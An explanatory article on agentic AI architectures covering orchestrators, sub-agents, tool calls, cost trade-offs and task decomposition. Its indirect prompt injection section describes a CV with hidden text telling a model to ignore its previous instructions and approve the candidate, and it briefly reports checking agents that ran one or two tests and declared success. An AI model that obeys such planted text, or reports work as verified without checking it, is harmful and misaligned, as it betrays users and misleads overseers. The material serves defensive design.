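# Agentic AI architectures: orchestrators, specialist sub-agents and the tools they call

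## What agents, orchestrators and tools are

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model for tasks such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or querying a database. Many systems use several agents for one request. The orchestrator (also called an overseer, lead agent, supervisor or manager) receives the user's request, assigns parts of it to other agents and combines their results. A sub-agent gets its task from another agent and usually specialises in one kind of work. The system's architecture is the builder's choice of which agents exist, which other agents each may call, and which tools each can use.

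### The agent loop

OpenAI's practical guide to building agents lists three components of an agent: a model, tools, and instructions on how to behave. The builder gives the model a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and the arguments it takes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model never receives the code behind the tool, only the description and, later, the results.

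Suppose someone asks an office assistant to find the notes from Tuesday's meeting, email a summary to the attendees and book a follow-up. If a single agent handles the request, the loop runs as follows.

1. The application, which is ordinary software, sends the model the request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions.
2. The model replies with a structured tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. Here the first call might name a calendar search and supply Tuesday's date.
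3. The application reads the name and the arguments and runs the search on the real calendar.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation, in this case an event record with a time, a place and the participants' addresses, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model replies with another tool call, which returns the process to step 2, or with plain text, which ends the loop.

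*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same cycle in three equations. Let hₜ be the history at step t, which begins with the task. The model picks an action aₜ = π(hₜ), the environment returns an observation oₜ = E(aₜ), and the new history is hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), where ⊕ means "append". Each action therefore depends on everything in the history, including the full text of every earlier tool result. If the agent read a long notes file at step 3, that file is still in the history when the model writes the email at step 6.

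The history has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Tool descriptions, arguments and results all take up room. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit that summarises older parts of the conversation when the window is nearly full. The summary may omit a specific instruction from the start of a long session, such as "don't invite the contractor", so the agent could lose that condition without any attack.

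### What the model does and what the software does

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model proposes a call, and software executes it, so ordinary code can intervene before the call runs. The builder can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the software refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

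The builder does not always control that checkpoint. For some tools, including web search and code execution, software on Anthropic's servers runs the operation, and the application usually learns of the call after it has finished.

The same division explains where passwords and access keys should be kept. Searching a real mailbox requires a login, but only the software that executes the search needs it. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that receives requests without credentials, adds the key and forwards them. Because the key never enters the model's context window, an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing it. The proxy can also log requests and block those to destinations that are not on an approved list.

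A proxy that adds the key to every permitted request will also add it to harmful ones, so hiding the key does little to prevent misuse of the mailbox itself. The separation is also a recommended pattern that a builder has to set up. An agent that can read files on a machine may find keys in a configuration file, and Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a directory of code can expose them.

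### The office assistant as a system of agents

One agent could hold every tool the office request needs. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment with simulated tools and tasks, has an office suite named Workspace that works this way, with 24 tools and 40 user tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, wanted to study attacks that cross from one agent to another, so they divided the tools of each suite among sub-agents and put an orchestrator above them. They named the result MultiAgentDojo. Its version of Workspace supplies the three sub-agents of the office assistant:

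- The Email agent has 9 tools, with which it reads, searches, sends and deletes emails.
- The Calendar agent has 7 tools, with which it reads the date and the events, and creates, cancels and reschedules events.
- The Drive agent has 8 tools, with which it lists, searches, reads, creates, shares and deletes files.

The boundaries between agents are a design decision. Peters-Gill and colleagues grouped the tools by similarity, but in the same benchmark's Travel suite a single agent handles flights, calendar and email.

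They also give a definition precise enough to reason about. A hierarchical agent-as-tool system is a triple M = (A, H, T):

- A is the set of agents A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ.
- H is a tree of who may call whom, with A₀ at the root. A pair (Aᵢ, Aⱼ) in H means that Aᵢ is the parent of Aⱼ and may call it.
- T is the set of all tools in the system. It is the union of the sets T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, where Tᵢ contains the tools that agent Aᵢ can use.

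For the office assistant this becomes:

- A = {A₀, A₁, A₂, A₃}, where A₀ is the orchestrator, A₁ the Email agent, A₂ the Calendar agent and A₃ the Drive agent.
- H = {(A₀, A₁), (A₀, A₂), (A₀, A₃)}.
- T₀ = ∅, while T₁ has 9 members, T₂ has 7 and T₃ has 8.

The sub-agents' tool sets add up to the 24 tools of the original suite, so the orchestrator has none. It can still act because the definition lets every agent call its children as well as its own tools. The orchestrator can call the Email, Calendar or Drive agent, but it cannot open a file or send a message itself.

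In this tree, the user deals only with the orchestrator, A₀, which takes the user's place for each sub-agent. The Email agent, for example, treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request. H contains no pair that links two sub-agents directly, so if the Email agent needs addresses from the calendar, they have to pass through the orchestrator.

The request could plausibly take four calls to sub-agents. The orchestrator calls the Calendar agent to get Tuesday's meeting and its participants, then calls the Drive agent to get the notes. It writes the summary without using a tool, then sends the text and the addresses to the Email agent with an instruction to email the summary to the participants. Finally, it calls the Calendar agent again to create the follow-up. In each call, the sub-agent runs its own complete loop, with separate tool calls and history.

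### Other arrangements

A tree with one orchestrator is one of several ways to connect agents. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, observe that every framework must define which agents can communicate and how the system chooses the next agent. The table shows both for five common arrangements, including the fixed sequence that Triedman and colleagues describe and the peer-to-peer and hybrid systems that Kim and colleagues define.

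| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | What determines the next step | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; there is one loop | The agent's model | One agent holds all 24 tools |
| Fixed sequence | Each agent and the next in line | An order the builder set in advance | Calendar, Drive, Email, then Calendar again |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | The orchestrator's model, after each result | The tree described above |
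| Peer-to-peer | Every agent and every other | The agents jointly, over rounds of discussion | The three specialists agree on a plan among themselves |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each sub-agent, plus some direct links | Mainly the orchestrator | The Calendar agent also sends addresses straight to the Email agent |

A fixed sequence is the easiest to inspect, since anyone can read the order before the system runs, but it handles unexpected results badly. If the Drive agent finds no notes, a fixed sequence still moves on to the Email agent's usual step, whereas an orchestrator can first have the Email agent look for notes that somebody sent as a message. The drawback of this flexibility is that agents' reports influence what the system does next. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata such as status reports and error messages. A "File not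 found" error is metadata that changes which agent runs next, even though it adds nothing to the summary.

More agents also mean more model calls. Kim and colleagues count up to k calls for a single agent limited to k steps, and on the order of r × n × k calls when an orchestrator runs r rounds with n sub-agents, each with the same limit. These are maximums, and a specialist with a narrow task may stop well short of its step limit.

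Two systems can both have an orchestrator that calls sub-agents, yet differ in how much each agent knows. In the systems that Triedman and colleagues studied, which used three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), each agent can see part of the history of the others' reasoning and actions. In the kit that Anthropic documents, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation, without the parent's earlier turns, and returns only its final response. In the second arrangement, the Drive agent could read ten files and add only one paragraph to the orchestrator's history. This saves space, but the orchestrator cannot check the paragraph against the files unless it asks for more.

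### Agent-as-tool calls and handoffs

One of the two ways an agent can involve another is an agent-as-tool call, in which it sends the other agent a message and gets a result back, as it would from a tool such as a calendar search. In Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, a developer adds a specialist to the orchestrator's list of tools, and the kit turns it into a function that accepts a string and returns the specialist's text response. The orchestrator's model then chooses among agents the same way it chooses among tools.

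In a handoff, the conversation moves to the other agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between a handoff and an agent-as-tool call on which agent should own the final answer to the user. The caller keeps ownership unless it hands the conversation off to the specialist. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent hands a customer off to a billing or refund agent. A handoff suits this case because the rest of the conversation is about billing or refunds.

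The office request suits agent-as-tool calls better than handoffs. If the orchestrator handed the conversation to the Drive agent, the Drive agent would find the notes and reply to the user, but the email and the booking would need another handoff to an agent with the right tools. An agent-as-tool call returns the notes to the orchestrator, the one agent that has all three parts of the request.

The difference also matters for security claims. The definition by Peters-Gill and colleagues covers only systems in which a call returns its value to the parent. A guarantee proved for such a system does not automatically hold for a product that uses handoffs, even if the product's marketing diagram looks the same.

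### Indirect prompt injection

Agents that read emails, files and web pages read text that strangers wrote. This exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads and so never needs access to the system. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the system supplies the instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example of the indirect kind. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data in the CV as an instruction.

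Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one.

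In Anthropic's documented format for the agent loop, the application returns each tool result in a labelled block inside a message with the user role. The label marks the text as coming from a tool. Training can make a model likely to take the label into account, but no mechanism in the model guarantees that it will.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection, and that training models to prioritize instructions, marking data as data and detecting attacks can only make a successful attack less likely. The argument is based on how current models work, so it does not rule out a better future design. Model developers appear to accept the conclusion for now. Anthropic, for example, states that it designs its models to resist such attacks, but it still recommends controls outside the model, such as a network rule that blocks the sending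 of customer data to an unknown server.

The damage a successful injection can do depends on the tools the agent can reach. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In the office assistant, anyone who knows the user's email address can get text to the Email agent, which also has tools for sending and deleting mail.

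## Deciding whether a task needs several agents

The office assistant could be one agent with 24 tools, or an orchestrator with three specialists. The single agent is worth testing seriously before anyone builds the orchestrator version. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better instructions for a single agent gave equivalent results.

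### What extra agents can add

According to Anthropic's guide, several agents consistently outperform one when the work divides into parts that can run in parallel, when one part fills the context window with text the other parts don't need, or when a single agent has too many tools to choose well among them.

Parallel work suits broad searches. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. An orchestrator divided the question among sub-agents, which found the correct answers. A single agent, searching slowly and one step at a time, failed to find them.

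A sub-agent with its own context window keeps unneeded text out of the calling agent's context. In Anthropic's customer-support example, a sub-agent reduces over 2,000 tokens of order history to the 50 to 100 that matter. Anthropic recommends using a separate context window when a subtask generates more than about 1,000 tokens, most of which the main task doesn't need.

Giving each agent a specialised set of tools reduces wrong tool choices. Anthropic treats 15 to 20 tools as a warning sign, and says an agent with 40 or more, spread over several services, often confuses similar operations. The office assistant has 24 tools, which is above the warning level but below 40.

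However, a single agent can address the last two problems. Tool search lets a model look up tool descriptions as it needs them. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85% and help the model choose the right tool more often. Compaction frees space in a full context window by summarising older conversation.

A lack of parallel work has no such remedy, and little of the office request can be done in parallel. The assistant must identify Tuesday's meeting before it can find the right notes, and it needs the notes before it can write the summary. Only the follow-up booking could run alongside another step.

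### What they cost

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from giving each agent its own copy of the background, passing messages between agents, and summarizing results.

Delay is harder to predict. Parallel agents finish sooner than the same agents working in turn. Anthropic cut its research system's time on complex queries by up to 90%, compared with an earlier version, by running sub-agents, and the tool calls within each, in parallel. But Anthropic says a multi-agent system often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does so much more computation. The research system's orchestrator also waited for each group of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

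Information also gets lost in messages between agents. A tester, for example, doesn't know why the implementer made a particular choice unless somebody writes it down. Coordination can take more tokens than the work itself, as it did in one Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a formal version of the argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M = g(C) the messages that a team derives from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

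I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C could write the messages M and then proceed exactly as their recipient would, so having C can never be worse. Having only M can be, if the messages left something out.

This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela show that the guarantee no longer holds when the agent effectively works from a degraded copy of C. A team that filters the material well may then do better. The inequality also doesn't cover sub-agents that fetch documents the single agent would never have opened, since those add information not in C.

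The experiments tested 2025 models (Qwen3, a DeepSeek-R1 variant and Gemini 2.5) on questions that require linking several facts. When all systems had the same budget of thinking tokens (the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning), a single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. The questions tested world knowledge rather than office work with tools, so the result supports the argument about messages but doesn't settle whether an assistant should use one agent or several.

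Agents can also fail to share what they know, so a team can do badly when each member holds only part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice among four candidates. Every agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. After a debate, the team chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all the criteria chose correctly in 92.5% of cases and used 777 tokens, compared with the team's 23,604. Every agent mentioned both of its further criteria in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might well share more.

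### The largest controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, and kept the prompts and tools the same across architectures. They tested single-agent, central-orchestrator, peer-to-peer and hybrid architectures, as well as an "independent" one, in which agents work separately and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.

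The table gives average success rates on the six benchmarks. Changes are relative to the single agent, so the +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best multi-agent result | Worst multi-agent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Central orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
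| Workbench | Email, calendar and other business tasks | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Central orchestrator, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change over all of these was −0.3%, but this average hides the differences between tasks. In Finance Agent, one sub-agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. PlanCraft tasks don't divide this way. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting.

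Workbench is the closest of the six to the office assistant. A central orchestrator scored 62.1% there, slightly worse than a single agent's 62.9%.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the 260 results. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

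0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from its mean. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. A team has less to gain when one agent already solves most tasks, while the cost of coordination remains.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below the estimate. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both of their statistical checks is the one for the single-agent score. That coefficient is positive, which means only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The −0.236, on which the threshold depends, has a p-value of 0.105 once they account for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

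They also checked the threshold on the two software benchmarks, where it matched 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each score rests on only 20 tasks and has an interval of roughly ±20 points. Some agreement would arise by chance, since a single-agent score that is low by bad luck is easier to beat than one that is high by good luck. The table also has exceptions, with Workbench well above 45% but still showing a small gain for peer-to-peer agents, and Terminal-Bench below 45% but showing almost none.

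#### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a central orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in execution traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. Task failure rates differ far less. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Agents under a central orchestrator failed 1.01 times as often as single agents.

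The ordering still makes sense, because an orchestrator can check one sub-agent's answer against another's before combining them. However, error amplification has no significant effect on success once the regression accounts for the other measures of coordination.

#### What the equation can predict

The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. Kim and colleagues calculated the figure by fitting the equation to four fifths of the configurations, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until they had predicted every configuration. A much simpler version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little.

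The other headline figure, 87%, is how often the equation identified the best of the five architectures for a configuration left out of the fitting. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a rule based on model capability alone would be right 54% of the time. The two headline figures are compatible, since an equation can rank five options correctly and still misjudge every score. But the omitted configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the equation would choose an architecture for a new kind of work.

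Three newer models were a harder test of the equation, though still on a familiar benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The equation predicted that the hybrid would score highest, at 56%, for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The hybrids actually scored 39% to 44%, and a central orchestrator or peer-to-peer system did best for each model, so the equation picked the wrong architecture all three times. The best team still beat the single agent for each model, by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for both Gemini models.

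### Why Anthropic found a much larger gain

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores in that report, so the relative gain could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

Kim and colleagues' average of −0.3% doesn't contradict this. Anthropic says its system is strongest on queries that need several independent lines of search, and Kim and colleagues also found their largest gain on that kind of work. Anthropic also says that tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding, are a poor fit.

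The second difference is the amount of computation. Anthropic analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that the main advantage of several agents is the larger number of tokens they can devote to a question. In its comparison, the multi-agent system could use more tokens than the single agent. Kim and colleagues tried to keep computation equal, so their result concerns what coordination itself adds.

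They may not have held it constant. They say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens. Yet their listed limits are 10 iterations for a single agent and up to 45 for a centrally orchestrated team (three sub-agents with three iterations each, over as many as five rounds). They also report about three times as many successes per token for the single agent, although it and the team succeeded almost equally often. If both results are right, the team used about three times as many tokens in total.

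Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a sensible rule for uneven comparisons like this. A team's gain is evidence for coordination only if the single agent had at least as much computation available, but a team that uses more computation and still doesn't gain has shown no benefit. By this rule, the losses on PlanCraft still show no benefit from coordination, but extra computation could account for part of the +80.8% on Finance Agent.

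Whether several agents appear to help also depends on what they are compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including part of Kim and colleagues' data. Some comparisons included both a single answer from one model and a stronger baseline, in which the model answered several times and software combined the answers, usually by majority vote. Multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the stronger baseline. In the study by Choi and colleagues, for example, one answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%.

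Across the nine studies, the teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average can't be used to estimate how often teams help in general. Voting is also of limited use to the office assistant, which has to act as well as choose an answer.

### Comparisons with models of 2026

Recent results on BrowseComp still favour several agents, by modest amounts. Anthropic's corrected system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent system. In a table R&D World (2026) compiled from system cards, Claude Opus 4.8 rises from 84.3% to 88.5%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 88.0% to 93.3%. The Mythos 5 gain removes 44% of the remaining failures, a substantial benefit given that the single agent already scored far above 45%. The scores alone don't show how much of that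 benefit came from extra tokens.

Using a better model can improve results as much as using several agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% as a single agent, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard, more than Opus 4.8 scored with several agents. The Opus 5 run had a budget of 10 million tokens and compacted its context at 200,000. In 2025, a strong reason to add agents was that one agent could not make good use of so many tokens, but compaction has weakened that reason.

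In its own August 2026 test, OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, also found that accuracy depended on effort. Claude Opus 5 answered 35.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly with one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25.

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents filling ten roles. The agents proposed designs for regional power systems, optimisation software calculated the results, and the agents revised their proposals. Running both setups on ten scenarios with each of two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, produced 20 pairs of plans. The single agent's plan was cheaper in nine pairs, the team's was cheaper in three, and the costs were identical in eight. No cost difference exceeded 0.3%.

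Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once. Their software also did the numerical optimisation and kept the cheapest acceptable plan from each search, which may have left little room for either design to outperform the other. Still, a team of ten roles had no visible advantage with two of the strongest current models.

### What gain would repay the cost

Anthropic found in 2025 that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. It is worth using only if its results are better by enough to justify about 11 chats' worth of extra tokens.

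Let V be the value of a successful result, L the loss from a failed one, and Δp the increase in the probability of success. The team is worth its cost when

Δp × (V + L) > 11c.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chat uses 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, so c is $0.02. The single agent then costs $0.08 per request and the team $0.30, a difference of $0.22. If a completed office request saves its user $5 of time and a failure does no further harm, the team must raise the success rate by 4.4 percentage points to cover the difference. For a request worth $1 it must add 22 points, and for one worth $0.20 no improvement is large enough. If failing the $5 request also means sending the wrong notes to a client, at a further loss of $15, a gain of 1.1 points is enough.

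Keeping the number of tokens per success constant is much harder, because the team would need 3.75 times the single agent's success rate. That is impossible if the single agent succeeds more than 26.7% of the time. If the 90.2% gain was in success rate, the team would still use about twice as many tokens per success at these multiples.

The multiples are uncertain. People probably give harder requests to multi-agent systems than to chats, so the multiples of 15 and 4 are not directly comparable. With Anthropic's range of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks, the gain needed for the $5 request is between 3.2 and 14.4 points. Using cheaper models as sub-agents might save money, but Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under a central orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

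The sums are larger for difficult research, where OpenRouter's best configuration cost $0.99 per question. A team of agents at 3.75 times that price would cost $2.72 more per question. If the team scored 5.3 points higher, as with Mythos 5, the extra cost would be justified only if a correct answer were worth more than about $51. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two models. Many legal and financial questions are worth that much, but booking a meeting rarely is.

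The same money could instead pay for retries. Three attempts by a single agent cost 12c, less than one by the team. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 87.5% of the time. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, which lowers that figure, and someone or something must reliably check the results. Retries also suit only work that can safely be repeated, so they could help with finding the notes but not with sending the email.

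### A short decision procedure

1. Build the single agent and measure its success rate, tokens and time on real requests. Anthropic began with about 20 queries, which was enough to reveal large effects. If the results are good enough, stop here.
2. Read the failures. Irrelevant text in the context, independent searches that one agent doesn't finish, and confusion among tools are reasons to consider more agents. A vague instruction is a reason to rewrite the instruction.
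3. Try the cheaper remedies: clearer prompts, tool search, compaction, a larger step limit or a stronger model. Where software can check the result and a failed attempt does no harm, try retries too.
4. Draw the proposed split and mark what each agent must know from the others. Keep together any steps that share most of their context or must follow one another. For the office request this argues for one agent, unless limits on what each agent may reach, a separate consideration, require a division.
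5. Run the team on the same requests, and give the single agent a comparable token budget. Put the measured costs into the inequality above in place of 4c and 15c.
6. Adopt the team only if its gain exceeds the threshold by more than the uncertainty in the test. Repeat the comparison when the model changes, since a new single agent may overtake the old team.

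## Splitting a request into goals for sub-agents

A sub-agent usually starts without the conversation that led to its task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant system, states that "the interface between orchestrator and subagent is fundamentally a prompt." The orchestrator therefore has to divide the request into parts that make sense on their own and write down what each sub-agent needs to know. The office request would probably suit a single agent, but suppose the company wants to keep mail, calendar and files separate, so the builder has chosen an orchestrator with three specialists.

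### From the outcome to the subtasks

It helps to start with the required outcome, which here is that everyone who attended Tuesday's meeting has a summary and the calendar contains a follow-up. The notes can come from either Drive or an email, because finding them is only a means to that outcome. Working back from the outcome gives five subtasks.

| Subtask | Agent | Needs | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
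| 1. Identify the meeting | Calendar | Tuesday's date | One event matches, with its title, time and participants' addresses |
| 2. Find the notes | Drive | 1 | A file's text clearly concerns that meeting, or the agent has listed the searches that failed |
| 3. Write the summary | Orchestrator | 2 | It covers every decision in the notes and adds nothing |
| 4. Send the summary | Email | 1 and 3 | The sent folder holds one message, to exactly the right addresses |
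| 5. Book the follow-up | Calendar | 1 and a date | One new event exists, with the right time and participants |

The third column marks the dependencies. Subtask 5 can run alongside 2, 3 and 4 if the user has given a date. If the date is in the notes, the booking has to wait for the Drive agent.

Anthropic advises builders to divide work by the context it requires rather than by type of work. Research on Asian and European markets splits well because neither half needs the other's material, but planning, writing and testing one software feature does not, because those steps share context. This rule favors giving subtask 3 to the Drive agent, which has already read the notes. For a page of notes, the choice makes little difference, and the orchestrator has more information about what the user wants. For a 40-page transcript, the Drive agent should probably write the summary, although the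 orchestrator then can't check it against the original.

The completion tests in the last column refer to files, messages and events wherever possible. An agent's statement that it has finished is weaker evidence, because the Email agent could truthfully report sending a message that went to the wrong people. Vague tests also make it easier for agents to take shortcuts. Anthropic recommends "Run the full test suite and report all failures" over "make sure it works", after seeing checking agents run one or two tests and declare success.

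### What to ask the user first

The office request leaves several things open. There may have been two meetings on Tuesday. "Those who attended" could mean everyone on the invitation or only the people who came. The user hasn't said when the follow-up should be.

The orchestrator should call the Calendar agent before it asks the user anything, because the calendar can show how many meetings there were. The calendar probably can't show who attended, and only the user can choose between several free afternoons, so it makes sense to ask the user both questions in one message before the Email agent sends anything.

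Current models are worse than people at finding out what a user wants. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for a simulated business user who described the job broadly and gave details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the relevant requirements, more than any other model, while human builders obtained 83%. The people kept returning to the user as they worked, with a median of more than 20 turns per attempt, whereas the models tended to ask their questions first and then build.

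Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result, and users don't want to answer 20 questions about one email. Builds that obtained more requirements scored higher (a correlation of 0.34), but mainly because the stronger models were better at both obtaining requirements and building. Among models of similar strength, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.29.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the orchestrator shows the user a plan and they settle it together before any agent acts. If the orchestrator has to replan during execution, it needs the user's approval again. For example, if a draft plan says "email the summary to all eight people on the invitation", the user can correct an assumption that the orchestrator might not have asked about.

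### Fixed plans and revised plans

Like a fixed sequence of agents, a plan fixed entirely in advance is easy to inspect but works badly when something unexpected happens. Ordinary software can also check that the agents follow the plan. The alternative is to revise the plan as results come in.

An influential early design of this kind came from Microsoft. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator that keeps two written records, or ledgers. The task ledger holds the facts it has been able to establish, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a step-by-step plan. The progress ledger holds the orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it asks itself at every step:

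1. Is the request complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or makes no progress. While the counter is 2 or below, the orchestrator gives the next instruction. Once it passes 2, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from the new ledger.

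Suppose the Drive agent in the office example finds no notes. The orchestrator might have it try a different search term, then a different folder. After a third failure, the orchestrator would rewrite the plan, perhaps guessing that somebody sent the notes by email. Magentic-One thus chooses its next instruction after every result but changes the plan only after repeated problems, so it can recover from small errors without discarding a sound plan.

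Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with one that only picked the next agent. The simpler orchestrator had no ledgers, but it also lacked a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions to the other agents, so the experiment can't show how much the ledgers contributed. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is now very old.

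Systems of 2026 often delegate in waves. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a main agent that sends out a group of sub-agents at once, reads their summaries, and decides whether to send out another. A task can use anything from earlier waves, so the waves follow the dependencies between tasks. In the office assistant, the Calendar agent would run in the first wave, the Drive agent in the second and the Email agent in the third. The follow-up booking could go into any wave after the first.

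Ding and colleagues also tested whether the main agent should have to plan before it acts. They sorted 166 workplace tasks by hand into 89 that warranted sub-agents and 77 that didn't, then ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the main agent could choose whether to plan, it used sub-agents in 9.0% of the tasks that didn't warrant them. When it had to call a planning agent first, this rose to 61.0%. But compulsory planning also helped with the tasks that did warrant sub-agents, cutting the share that the main agent did alone from 52.8% to 15.7%. Planning first seems to have made the model delegate more often whether or not the task called for it.

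Even an excellent plan had limited value. Ding and colleagues gave the same model their own ideal division of each task. In the cases where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it completed, it took about 13% fewer steps than a single agent but cost about 3.2 times as much, judging by their efficiency and cost indices.

The orchestrator in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps a stricter version of the task ledger outside the conversation. Each entry records a task's identifier, description, owner and status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. No program could have made that check on Magentic-One's plan, which was written in prose that only a model could interpret.

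### How Anthropic's research system delegates

Anthropic's account of its research system, published in June 2025, follows a question from the first plan to the finished report:

1. The lead agent thinks through an approach, judging how complex the question is, how many sub-agents it needs and what each should do.
2. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The system truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens, and without a saved copy the plan could disappear in the middle of the work.
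3. It creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, each with its own research task.
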